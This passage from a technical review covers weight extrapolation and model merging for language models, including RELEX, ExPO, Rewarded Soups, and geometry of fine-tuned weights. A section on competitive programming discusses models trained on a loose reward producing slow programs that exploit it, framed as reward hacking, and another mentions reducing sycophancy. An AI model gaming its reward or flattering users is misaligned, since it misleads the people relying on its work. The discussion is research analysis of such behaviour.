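| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

RELEX roughly matched full training with 15% to 20% of the training steps. It beat the two-checkpoint method, which extends a straight line through two checkpoints, by 1.2 points for the smallest model, 2.8 for the middle one and only 0.2 for the largest. The comparison with ExPO is weaker than it looks because ExPO also extends a straight line through two sets of weights. Its scores can differ from the two-checkpoint method's only through the choice of checkpoints or the distance moved.

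The paper's detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that improvement continues up to 10 to 20 times beyond the observed steps. The abstract gives the example of observing 50 steps and predicting step 1,000.

| Model | Steps observed | Accuracy at step 500 | At step 750 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
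| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

With 50 observed steps, all three models were worse at step 1,000 than at step 500, and the largest fell far below its accuracy before training. Observing more steps helped the smallest and largest models but made predictions further ahead worse for the middle one. Wei and colleagues say developers have to test each model family to find the right window. That testing reduces the amount of training saved, and a developer who stops early has no full run to compare with.

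### A useful model or a correct prediction

RELEX can match the accuracy of a future checkpoint without accurately predicting its weights. For the smallest model, Wei and colleagues compared the actual weight differences with those predicted from the first 75 steps. At step 500, the predicted difference was 2.7 times as long as the actual one, and the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.35, an angle of about 70°.

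The predicted model had moved roughly 0.95 times the real distance in the real direction (2.7 × 0.35), and about 2.5 times the real distance at right angles to it. The sideways movement apparently did little harm, since the model's accuracy matched that of full training. The method therefore found a different model that was about as good at these problems, which is closer to ExPO's aim than to forecasting where training would go.

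Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, dispute the assumption of linearity. They fitted lines to the first ten checkpoints of a run and predicted the next five. For more than half of the weight updates, R² was below zero, meaning the line predicted the later values worse than their average would have. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, report an R² above 0.98 for most blocks.

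The higher figure measures how well a line fits checkpoints already known, and the lower one measures how well it predicts new ones. The groups also use "rank one" differently. RELEX finds one direction for a block's path over time, while Chen and colleagues find the largest component of the change in each weight matrix at each checkpoint, and this component can rotate from one checkpoint to the next.

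Their own method trains a small predictor to follow a curved path, and cuts computation by about 37.5%. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the line in RELEX with a neural network, which did slightly better at some steps and slightly worse at others. A cubic curve reduced accuracy to almost zero by step 300. *RISE* (2026), another extrapolation method, reports that three directions captured about 87% of the variance in its training runs. A straight line therefore approximates the path usefully over short distances, but the path is not strictly straight.

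### Extrapolating between a loose and a strict reward

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates along the line between two models trained on different rewards, whereas the methods described so far extend the path of one training run. It combines the idea of Rewarded Soups with extrapolation. The researchers are mainly from Meta's FAIR laboratory and are separate from the group behind ExPO.

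Their task was competitive programming, where a program must give the right output within limits on time and memory. Simple programs that try every possibility often work on small inputs but are too slow for large ones. The researchers defined a series of rewards that differ only in which tests count:

R_k = 1 if the program passes every test whose input is shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise

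They used k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, plus a final reward that requires passing all tests. A program that earns a strict reward also earns every looser one. A slow program that handles inputs of a few hundred characters but not tens of thousands might earn R_3 without earning R_5.

They trained a separate model on each reward, starting from the same supervised checkpoint and changing nothing else. They did this for a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used the larger model in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and working in a terminal with access to files. Every evaluation used the full tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems.

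On hard problems, stricter rewards mainly changed how the models failed. When the larger model without tools was trained only on tests up to 10^3 characters, 17.3% of its attempts ran out of time or memory, and 37.5% gave wrong answers or crashed. Training on all tests changed these figures to 8.7% and 49.0%, while the solve rate stayed about the same. The smaller model showed the same trade-off on problems of medium difficulty.

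The researchers then combined the weights of a loose-reward and a strict-reward model. Their coefficient α is already a position on a line, and in this report's notation the formula is

θ_loose + t(θ_strict − θ_loose)

This line starts at the loose model (t = 0), not at the model from before reinforcement learning, and reaches the strict model at t = 1. At t = 2 the coefficients are −1 for the loose model and 2 for the strict one, whereas a rewarded soup allows only non-negative coefficients.

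Between t = 0 and t = 1, the averaged models reproduced the trade-off that had otherwise required a series of training runs. Past t = 1, resource-limit failures became rarer than in the strict model, and correctness failures became more common. Below t = 0, the opposite happened. In the main experiment, which used the larger model with the Python tool, the solve rate on hard problems stayed nearly flat from t = −0.5 to t = 1.5.

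With stronger extrapolation, the solve rate dropped because of format errors, which mostly occurred when the model reached its token limit before submitting a usable program. The pattern was similar in the other settings and for the smaller model, which had a narrower stable range.

Extrapolation also made some correct programs faster. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, the extrapolated model's programs (t = 2) ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.27. Where the strict model's program took more than a second, the speedup was 1.30 times. A judge model attributed about 48% of the clear improvements to better algorithms or data structures and 33% to smaller savings, such as faster reading of input.

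This comparison excludes every problem that the extrapolated model no longer solved, and t = 2 lies outside the range where the solve rate was nearly flat. The speedup is therefore a gain only for someone willing to accept any resulting loss in solved problems.

### Whether this suppresses reward hacking

Zheng and colleagues present their method as a simple way to control a form of reward hacking. Training on a loose reward makes slow programs more common because they still count as successes. Subtracting the weights of the model trained on the loose reward from those of the model trained on a strict reward gives a direction away from slow programs, and moving past the strict model in that direction reduces them further.

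The method controls how often programs run out of time or memory, but it replaces those failures with wrong answers instead of producing more working programs. Of the hard problems on which the loosest model hit a resource limit, 43.7% became correctness failures under the strictest reward.

Many of the slow programs were correct, so they were not exploits in a harmful sense. When the researchers allowed 100 times as much running time, 16% to 40% of them passed every test. A judge model then examined most of the rest. Overall, only 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures turned out to be incorrect, and the others counted as correct but too slow. A user who can wait would prefer those to a fast program that gives the wrong answer.

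One hard problem is to find where a set of falling bars will come to rest. In one attempt, the loose model tested several clever methods, saw that they gave wrong results, and submitted a plain step-by-step simulation instead. It solved the problem in all five attempts, while the strict model gave a wrong answer in each of its five.

The term "reward hacking" also fits less well past t = 1. Slow programs exploit the loose reward, but the strict reward already rejects them, so extrapolating beyond the strict model corrects a remaining weakness in its programs rather than exploitation of its own reward. The method also needs a reward strict enough to detect the unwanted behaviour, and developers facing reward hacking often lack one.

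The researchers tried partial credit by training a model on the average of all six rewards, but it ended up on the same trade-off curve between resource-limit and correctness failures. Under the product formula behind MOD, the optimum for an averaged reward only recombines the optima for the separate rewards, which may explain this result. That formula assumes a KL penalty, which these runs did not use, so it applies here only by analogy.

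The most practical benefit may come from using several models together. The solve rate hardly changed with t, but 47% of the hard problems were solved at some positions and not at others. Five models from different positions, including extrapolated ones, solved 3.3% more problems than the best single model when the group and the single model each had 250 attempts per problem, but the researchers chose those five on the same benchmark. On newer problems, a group chosen in advance helped only with large numbers of attempts and submissions.

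### Why the two runs should differ in one respect

Subtracting two sibling models removes what they have in common. Suppose the loose run changes the starting weights by C + L and the strict run by C + S, where C is what both runs learned, and L and S are what each learned separately. The model at position t is then

θ0 + C + (1 − t)L + tS

The shared part C, which should include most of the general programming skill, keeps a coefficient of 1 at every t. ExPO would multiply C by t as well. This difference may be why the Meta models remained usable at t = 1.5, while Storm-7B collapsed under ExPO at t = 1.1, although the models and training differ in many other ways.

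If the two runs also used different data or trained for different lengths of time, L and S would include the effects of those differences too. Extrapolation would amplify them, and nobody could tell which difference had caused a change in behaviour. For example, the Meta researchers trained one model to succeed on its first attempt and another to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but the two models were also at different stages of training. Averaging them gave a smooth trade-off, but at t = −0.5 and t = 1.5 the models did worse both on single attempts and over 100 attempts.

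Even the models in a well-controlled pair differ partly by accident, because each learns from its own randomly sampled programs. If the accidental changes in the two runs are independent and equally large, their combined size is √[(1 − t)² + t²] times that of one run. This is 0.71 at the midpoint, 1.58 at t = −0.5 or 1.5, and 2.24 at t = −1 or 2. Averaging therefore reduces accidental changes, while extrapolation increases them symmetrically about the midpoint. The nearly flat range in the main experiment, from −0.5 to 1.5, is also symmetrical about the midpoint, but this doesn't prove that accidental changes caused the format errors.

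Even with the reward controlled, the squared weight difference was spread almost evenly over the larger model's 64 layers. But swapping only the middle 32 layers between the loose and strict models reproduced the whole change in behaviour, and eight of those layers accounted for about half of it. Extrapolating only those layers might cause fewer side effects.

### Steering with opposed fine-tunes

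Other researchers have used the same subtraction without reinforcement learning. Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic by subtracting a single fine-tune, so their vector also contained whatever else the model had learned from the toxic comments. Using two opposed fine-tunes removes much of this extra content, because both share it.

Fierro and Roger took this approach in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). They fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, subtracted one from the other, and added a multiple of the result to the model they wanted to change:

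θ_new = θ + k(θ_positive − θ_negative)

They used this to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The method often generalised to unfamiliar situations better than activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal signals while it runs. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues likewise take the difference between models trained on contrasting writing styles and add it to a base model to control a style's strength.

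Both of these methods can add the direction to a third model, while the Meta researchers stayed on the line through their two trained models, so the step sizes are not directly comparable. If θ is the midpoint between the two fine-tunes, k = 0.5 only gives the positive fine-tune, and extrapolation starts above that. Even a small k gives weights that were not tested in either fine-tuning run if θ is a model with other training.

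The training data differ too. Opposed fine-tunes use examples of the behaviour that the developer wants to increase or reduce. With the Meta rewards, the difference between the models came from which programs passed the tests, without any program being labelled as slow. The approach can therefore be used where examples are hard to write but a test can be made stricter or looser. It also gives the developer less control over what the direction contains, as the increase in wrong answers showed.

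## What is known about the geometry of the weights

ExPO and Rewarded Soups depend on different assumptions about how reward varies with the weights, and these cannot both hold for the same model and reward. ExPO can help only if reward is still rising at t = 1. The lemmas behind Rewarded Soups assume that each specialist is at the peak of its own reward, where a step in any direction can only lower it.

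### One curve for both methods

A parabola is the simplest curve that covers both cases. Let r(t) be the reward at position t on the line from the starting model through the trained one:

r(t) = r0 + gt − (h/2)t²

Here r0 is the starting model's reward, g is the slope at the start, and h is the curvature, which bends the line downwards. The reward peaks at t* = g/h. If t* = 1, training has reached the peak and any extrapolation lowers the reward. If t* is above 1, the best α is t* − 1. If t* is below 1, training has overshot the peak, and moving the weights back to t* maximises the reward.

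With t* = 1.3, the best α is 0.3. A parabola is symmetrical about its peak, so at α = 0.6 the reward has fallen back to its value at t = 1. At the best α, extrapolation adds (t* − 1)²/(2t* − 1) times the gain from training, which is 6% of the training gain for t* = 1.3 and 376% for t* = 9.

The KL penalty allows one model to fit both pictures. Near the starting model, the KL divergence grows roughly with t², so it can be written as (k/2)t². Training then maximises r(t) − β(k/2)t², which peaks at g/(h + βk). If training has converged at t = 1, then g = h + βk, and the reward without the penalty peaks at

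t* = 1 + βk/h

The model is at the peak of the penalised reward, as the lemmas require, and short of the peak of the plain reward, as ExPO requires. The best α is βk/h, so the best extrapolation is larger when the penalty is stronger.

Zheng and colleagues' scores for zephyr-7b show how well a parabola describes a real model. The table compares the extra reward from extrapolation with the predictions of a straight line and of a parabola assumed to peak at the best α.

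| Preference data used | Peak t* | Gain on a parabola | Measured gain | Gain on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 2.07 | 2.60 | 4.40 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The measured gain lies between the two predictions in every case, so reward rises more linearly than a parabola would. Past the best α, it also falls faster than a parabola would. For the 20% run, a parabola would keep some gain until α = 5, but the model was already worse than θ1 at α = 4. For the 40% run, the best α was 0.5, so a parabola would keep some gain until α = 1.0, but the gain was gone at 0.6. A developer who overshoots the best α therefore has less margin than the parabola suggests.

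In principle, a developer could estimate the peak without extrapolating at all, by also scoring the model halfway between θ0 and θ1:

t* = ½ + [r(1) − r(0)] / (4[2r(½) − r(0) − r(1)])

When the peak is at t* = 1.3, the halfway model's score exceeds the average of the two endpoints' scores by 16% of the gain from training. At t* = 9, the difference is only 1.5%, which sampling noise would usually hide. Interpolation can therefore be used to detect a nearby peak, but not to justify a long step.

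### Why the coefficients of a soup might total more than one

The same reasoning applies to several rewards. Suppose reward i falls by η‖θ − p_i‖² with distance from its peak p_i, with the same curvature η for every reward. Suppose also that every run stops short by the same factor, so that p_i = θ0 + t*(θ_i − θ0). For a user with weights μ_i, the best model is the weighted average of the peaks:

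θ̂ = θ0 + t* · Σ μ_i(θ_i − θ0)

This is an ordinary rewarded soup with λ = μ, moved further from the starting model by ExPO with α = t* − 1, so the coefficients on the weight differences sum to t* instead of 1. In the earlier example of two specialists that stop halfway to their peaks, t* is 2. Doubling the average's distance from the starting model moves it from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.5) and raises its score on each reward from 0.375 to the best possible 0.5. If the runs stop short by different factors, each weight difference needs its own scaling factor.

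Coefficients that total more than one can also help when each specialist has already maximised its own reward. Let the starting model be at (0, 0), with R1 = 1 − (x − 1)² and R2 = 1 − (y − 1)². The specialists at (1, 0) and (0, 1) each maximise their own reward. Their average scores 0.75 on each reward, but adding both weight differences in full to the starting model gives (1, 1), which scores 1 on both. This works because each reward depends only on the weight that its own specialist changed.

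A developer can extrapolate each specialist alone to tell whether training stopped early or the specialists are at their peaks and do not interfere with each other. Extrapolation raises the specialist's own reward in the first case and lowers it in the second.

The extrapolation in Bone Soups differs from both situations. Xie and colleagues use some negative coefficients, but the coefficients still sum to one (2 and −1, for example), so they extend the line between two trained models instead of moving the mixture away from θ0. *SALSA* (2024) measured reward along such a line between two supervised versions of Gemma 7B. Reward peaked at the midpoint and fell on either side. In the plane through three such models, reward was higher inside the triangle they form than outside it. These results are consistent with a single peak surrounded by the trained models, but they don't cover moving outwards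 from the starting model.

### Tests of extrapolated soups

The most direct test is Liu's PEO, which trained one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness with DPO. The table gives the best total coefficient on each weight difference and compares the resulting model with an ordinary soup on the AlpacaEval instructions. Lower harm scores are better.

| Base model | Harmlessness coefficient | Helpfulness coefficient | Helpfulness, soup → extrapolated | Harm, soup → extrapolated |
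|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1.75 | 0.5 | 3.01 → 13.11 | −11.15 → −12.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.83 → 12.06 | −11.02 → −12.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.75 | 1.0 | 7.39 → 8.72 | −10.80 → −11.23 |
| Gemma 2B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 7.77 → 11.70 | −9.99 → −11.97 |

The totals range from 2.25 to 2.75. The extrapolated models beat the soups on 38 of 40 scores over five sets of prompts. The method includes an averaging step, but the best setting for every base model was to skip it and start from the harmlessness model alone.

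The coefficients on harmlessness are well above 1, which suggests that training stopped early. Liu's low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is consistent with this. But the search always added at least a tenth of each weight difference, so it never extrapolated one specialist alone. It is therefore hard to tell whether the large coefficients reflect early stopping or the combination of the two specialists.

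The results for Gemma and Mistral do not fit ExPO's argument either. On the AlpacaEval instructions, training for helpfulness lowered Gemma's helpfulness score slightly, from 7.86 to 7.72, and Mistral's from 7.66 to 6.71. Training for harmlessness did not raise either score. Since neither kind of training had improved helpfulness, extrapolation should have lowered the scores further, yet both extrapolated models scored higher than any trained one. Perhaps the two changes improve helpfulness when combined, or perhaps the search exploited errors in the reward model that guided it.

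Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, let each coefficient vary separately between 0 and 1, so two coefficients could sum to as much as 2. They used DPO to train low-rank adapters for LLaMA-2 7B, with and without a penalty on statistical dependence between the two weight differences.

| Training | Coefficients | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
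|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Total 1 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary DPO | Total up to 2 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| With dependence penalty | Total 1 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| With dependence penalty | Total up to 2 | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Larger totals helped in both cases, but much less after training with the penalty. No coefficient exceeded 1, so this method never goes past a specialist along its own line, and the gains are possible even if every specialist is already at its peak. Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *OPDArena*) also give a proof that weight differences combine better when they are more independent. The proof assumes that dependence lowers reward, which is what it is meant to show, so the support for the claim comes from the experiment.

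A third test, reported by Erdogan (2026) in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, failed. Erdogan used DPO to train one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on helpfulness and another on verbosity, then mixed the two, keeping the coefficient on helpfulness at 1 while raising the one on verbosity. The table shows how often the mixture assigned the higher likelihood to the more helpful answer in a pair, where guessing would give 50%. The last column is for a version of the model that Erdogan forced to be exactly linear in its weights.

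| Helpfulness coefficient | Verbosity coefficient | Ordinary DPO | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.2% | 76.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 79.9% | 78.5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 66.6% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 38.9% | 79.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 44.9% | 73.9% |

The ordinary average works well, but accuracy falls below chance when the coefficients total 1.4. The two ordinary weight differences were nearly perpendicular in most layers, so perpendicular changes can still interfere with each other. The linear version of the network barely changes until the verbosity coefficient is far above 1, so the collapse must come from the nonlinear relationship between the network's weights and its outputs.

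The comparison is not quite fair to ordinary DPO, because its helpfulness run used a learning rate five times that of the linear version and 100 times Liu's. Liu's lower rate may be why Liu could use totals above 2. The paper's reward scores for generated answers are less useful than these accuracies, because the helpfulness model with no verbosity added scores 31.5 in one sweep and about 51 in the other two.

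### What DPO's loss implies about the direction

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out which direction DPO should take if the network were linear in its weights. Each preference pair i has a gradient vector

Φ_i = β[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Each preference pair moves the weights in the direction that most quickly raises the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The total weight change, Δθ, is the sum of these moves, and a pair contributes more the longer the model gets it wrong or only narrowly right. If some weight change can get every pair right, the direction of Δθ converges to the one that gives the hardest pairs the largest margin.

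In this linear approximation, the DPO loss sets no finite length for Δθ. Once Δθ gives every training pair a positive margin, doubling it widens every margin and lowers the loss again. DPO's penalty does not prevent this, because β only rescales the margins. The loss therefore keeps falling as t increases, so if reward peaks at a finite t, either the network has stopped behaving linearly or the reward model measures something that the training pairs do not.

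The theory also describes how the direction changes during training. At the first step every pair counts equally, so Δθ follows the average over all the data. Later, the easy pairs stop contributing. Sasaki and Sato tracked 1,000 pairs while training Llama 3 8B. After one pass through the data, the most influential tenth of the pairs accounted for 12% of the total weight, close to an equal share. After three passes they accounted for 52%. For Mistral 7B, the share rose from 11% to 44%.

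This may explain why Zheng and colleagues found that training the 20% run of zephyr-7b for more passes lowered the best reward that extrapolation could reach. The later passes may have fitted a few difficult or mislabelled pairs. That explanation does not cover why the 40% run extrapolated worse than the 20% run, since both saw each example only once, and the weight is still spread evenly during the first pass.

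For Rewarded Soups, the more relevant finding is that DPO's gradient vectors overlap less than those of supervised training. Preferred and rejected answers share many words, so much of the gradient cancels. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient vector were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for supervised training. Sasaki and Sato then compared the 1% of GPT-2's weights with the largest average gradients on each of two preference tasks. The two sets overlapped by 11% to 25% for DPO and by 49% to 68% for supervised training.

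The paper's headline figure, that DPO reduces interference between tasks by a factor of 11 to 35, is less convincing than the overlap figures, which do not depend on scale. It is the product of one task's direction and the other task's average gradient, with no correction for the gradient's length. DPO's gradients include the factor β, and at the common setting of 0.1 this alone would reduce the product tenfold.

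Merging also reduced performance less after DPO than after supervised training. On GPT-2 Medium, adding the helpfulness and harmlessness weight changes together lowered performance by about 0.03 on each task after DPO, compared with 0.11 and 0.10 after supervised training. Nobody has repeated the overlap or merging tests on a larger model. Erdogan's failure also shows that a small overlap at the starting weights may not last as the weights move away from them.

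### Angles between methods, seeds and learning rates

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* measured the cosine between the weight changes produced by several training methods. The cosine is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near 0 means that two changes have little in common, not that they conflict.

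The study trained low-rank adapters in the attention layers of Qwen3-4B, using the same answers to mathematics problems for each method. Three methods imitate the answers: supervised fine-tuning uses all of them, RFT uses only the correct ones, and RIFT weights them by reward. The cosines between these three methods' adapters were about 0.97. DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, had a cosine of 0.57 with supervised fine-tuning, although neither uses the reward. A version of GRPO that learns from the fixed answers had a cosine of about 0.74.

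DPO's weight difference was nearly orthogonal to those of the imitation methods, with cosines of about 0.06, and was about 13 times smaller. GRPO's also became nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.025, once the model learned from its own answers instead of the fixed collection. Much of the agreement between methods therefore comes from training on the same text.

The random seed affected the direction of the weight changes more than the choice of imitation method did. With the same seed, the changes from supervised fine-tuning and RFT had a cosine of 0.996. Two supervised runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. The seed had this effect because an adapter's change to a weight matrix is a product BA, where A starts from random values and determines which inputs the adapter responds to. Across seeds, the main output direction agreed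 almost perfectly (0.99), but the main input direction barely agreed (0.07).

Although the adapters from the two seeds were almost perpendicular, interpolating between them raised the loss by only 0.004 at the midpoint, so they were close to interchangeable. A low cosine similarity alone therefore does not show that models have learned different things or that averaging them will fail.

Raising the learning rate tenfold also changed the direction of the weight difference, giving it a cosine of about 0.55 with the original, and made it about three times as long. Training at a higher learning rate is therefore not equivalent to extrapolating, which changes only the length. The DPO run used one-tenth of the others' learning rate and far less data, about 1,800 pairs compared with 75,000 answers. The learning rate alone would not reduce the cosine to 0.06, but the study can't show how much of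 the rest of the reduction comes from the loss and how much from the data.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) found that DPO's weight differences on Llama 3.1 8B pointed in almost the same direction across three seeds, with average cosines of about 0.998. The Qwen3 runs gave a very different result, possibly because the seeds here changed only the order of the data and not the starting values of an adapter.

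The cosine between PPO runs was 0.93 for models trained towards helpfulness and 0.87 for models trained away from it, but only 0.26 for the difference between the two. Most of what the PPO runs shared was evidently common to both goals, so subtracting it left mainly noise. Other methods that steer a model by subtracting opposed fine-tunes could have the same problem. The DPO vectors stayed at 0.999 after the same subtraction. In *WARP*, Ramé and colleagues' copies were nearly perpendicular after reinforcement learning, which also suggests that DPO finds a more repeatable direction.

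### Whether a barrier separates DPO from RIFT

In the Qwen3 study, the loss rises from 2.25 through 3.82 and 7.06 to 8.64 along the line from the RIFT model to the DPO model. It never exceeds the DPO model's loss, so these numbers do not support the study's claim of a sharp barrier between the two models or its conclusion that interpolation "destroys the solution".

Whether this counts as a barrier depends on the definition. Frankle and colleagues subtract the average of the endpoint losses from the highest loss on the line, which works when the endpoints are about equally good. Here that would give a barrier of 3.2 even if the loss rose linearly from one endpoint to the other. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) define the barrier as the greatest height of the loss above the straight line between the endpoint losses, which suits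 unequal endpoints.

The loss on that straight line is 5.45 halfway to DPO and 7.04 three-quarters of the way. The paper does not say where its two middle values were measured. If they were measured at those points, the first is well below the line and the second, 7.06, is only 0.02 above it, so there is no barrier. If the 7.06 was measured 60% of the way along, the loss there is about one point above the line.

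The measure is biased against models that reason before answering, which is a bigger problem. The DPO model has the worst loss of the models on these lines, but it solved 94.2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 94.0% for the untrained Qwen3 model and 87.6% for the supervised one.

DPO barely changed this model's weights, so interpolating from RIFT to DPO mostly removes RIFT's change and returns the model to its starting point. The loss probably rises because the model goes back to reasoning before it answers, as it did originally. Sampling full solutions from the interpolated models and grading them would show whether any ability is lost between the two endpoints.

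### Separate clusters and shared features

Juneja and colleagues provide better evidence for barriers between fine-tuned language models. They compared copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, that differed only in the random seed. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but some had learned a shortcut and answered yes whenever the two sentences used the same words. Those models would accept that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat".

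Models that used the shortcut were linearly connected to each other, and so were models that took account of grammar. Loss on ordinary sentences rose along the straight line between a model in one group and a model in the other. Models clustered in the same way on two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging grammar. Models near the edge of the shortcut cluster sometimes drifted towards the other cluster with further training, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly separated.

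Two specialists trained on different rewards are more likely to learn different strategies than two runs on the same data. But BERT is small by current standards, and each of the BERT runs added a new output layer with random starting weights. Preference training adds no such layer to the language model, so its runs start with more in common.

The study also plotted the loss over planes through three models. On some planes, the loss was higher in the middle of the triangle formed by the models than along its edges. A developer who mixes three or more specialists therefore has to test mixtures of all of them, not just pairs.

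Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked inside the networks instead of at the loss. They fine-tuned copies of a pre-trained model on different tasks and compared the internal signals, or features, at each layer ℓ. They found that approximately

f^(ℓ)((1 − λ)θ1 + λθ2) ≈ (1 − λ)f^(ℓ)(θ1) + λf^(ℓ)(θ2)

Averaging two models' weights produced features close to the average of the two models' features, in both direction and size. This held for image classifiers and for T5, even when the two models' losses on a given task were too different to meet the usual definition of linear mode connectivity. The result extends Lemma 4 of Rewarded Soups from the final output to every layer.

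The relationship was more accurate with more pre-training and with a closer match between the pre-training and fine-tuning data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. The small effect of task similarity is encouraging for soups of conflicting rewards, although Zhou and colleagues did not test preference-trained models.

If the relationship held exactly for the final logits, there could be no barrier in the ordinary training loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. There are barriers between Juneja and colleagues' clusters, so the relationship must fail there. Even perfectly linear logits would not rule out a barrier in average reward. Average reward depends on probabilities, which follow an S-shaped curve as the logits change, so a mixture could still score below the weighted average of its specialists.

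Zhou and colleagues also tested the relationship on models built by adding and subtracting weight differences. In their main tests of the features, they moved no model more than 0.8 of a full weight difference from the starting weights. The results therefore support averaging but provide little evidence about positions beyond t = 1.

### The open questions and how to answer them

Nobody knows how far the linear range extends for any preference-trained model. A developer could find out by repeating the logit comparison already suggested for θ2 at many positions, say from t = 0 to t = 10. The range ends where the error becomes a sizeable share of the predicted change. Doing this for a short DPO run and a finished one would show whether α = 8 stays inside the linear range or works despite leaving it.

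It is also unclear whether the range of extrapolation depends on how far the weights have moved or on the direction. Distance alone is a poor guide, since Shiromani found that a weight change of the same size affects outputs far more after DPO than after supervised training. A test would need several runs from the same θ0, with different learning rates, data and losses, each extrapolated until its reward starts to fall. If this happens at a similar length of Δθ in every run, the limit depends on distance. If it happens at a similar KL divergence from the starting model, the size of the change in behaviour matters more. If neither measure is similar across runs, the limit depends on what each run has learned.

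The differences in curvature that set the bound in Lemma 3 are also still unmeasured for language models. A rough estimate needs only three models, the two specialists and their midpoint. On the line between them, the curvature of reward k is

h_k = 4[2R_k(midpoint) − R_k(θ1) − R_k(θ2)]

Comparing h_1 with h_2 shows whether the two rewards curve by similar amounts. Repeating the measurement while interpolating only one block of layers at a time would show how much the ratio between h_1 and h_2 varies across the network.

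The curvature may also depend on the prompt. *Evolutionary Soups* tried many coefficients on each prompt and found that the best ones differed from the user's preference weights and changed between prompts. For a user who values helpfulness and harmlessness equally, a safe question may need more of the helpfulness specialist and a risky one more of the harmlessness specialist. Choosing the best coefficient after seeing the scores also favours coefficients that scored well by chance, so a fair estimate would choose the coefficient on one set of sampled answers and score it on another.

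Most soup experiments used low-rank adapters, and full fine-tuning may behave differently. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier between adapters grew with training but stayed below 0.35, even after training long enough to overfit badly. The paper attributes this to the low-rank constraint, which it says keeps the models close to the pre-trained weights. Testing that explanation requires training the same specialists with adapters and with full fine-tuning, on the same data and to the same reward, then comparing their barriers and the largest usable α for each.

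Such a test should use several seeds and average the products BA. Averaging the A and B matrices of two adapters separately gives ¼(B1A1 + B1A2 + B2A1 + B2A2), which halves each specialist's contribution relative to averaging the products and adds two cross terms that neither run trained. With different seeds, those terms could make adapters appear harder to merge than they are.
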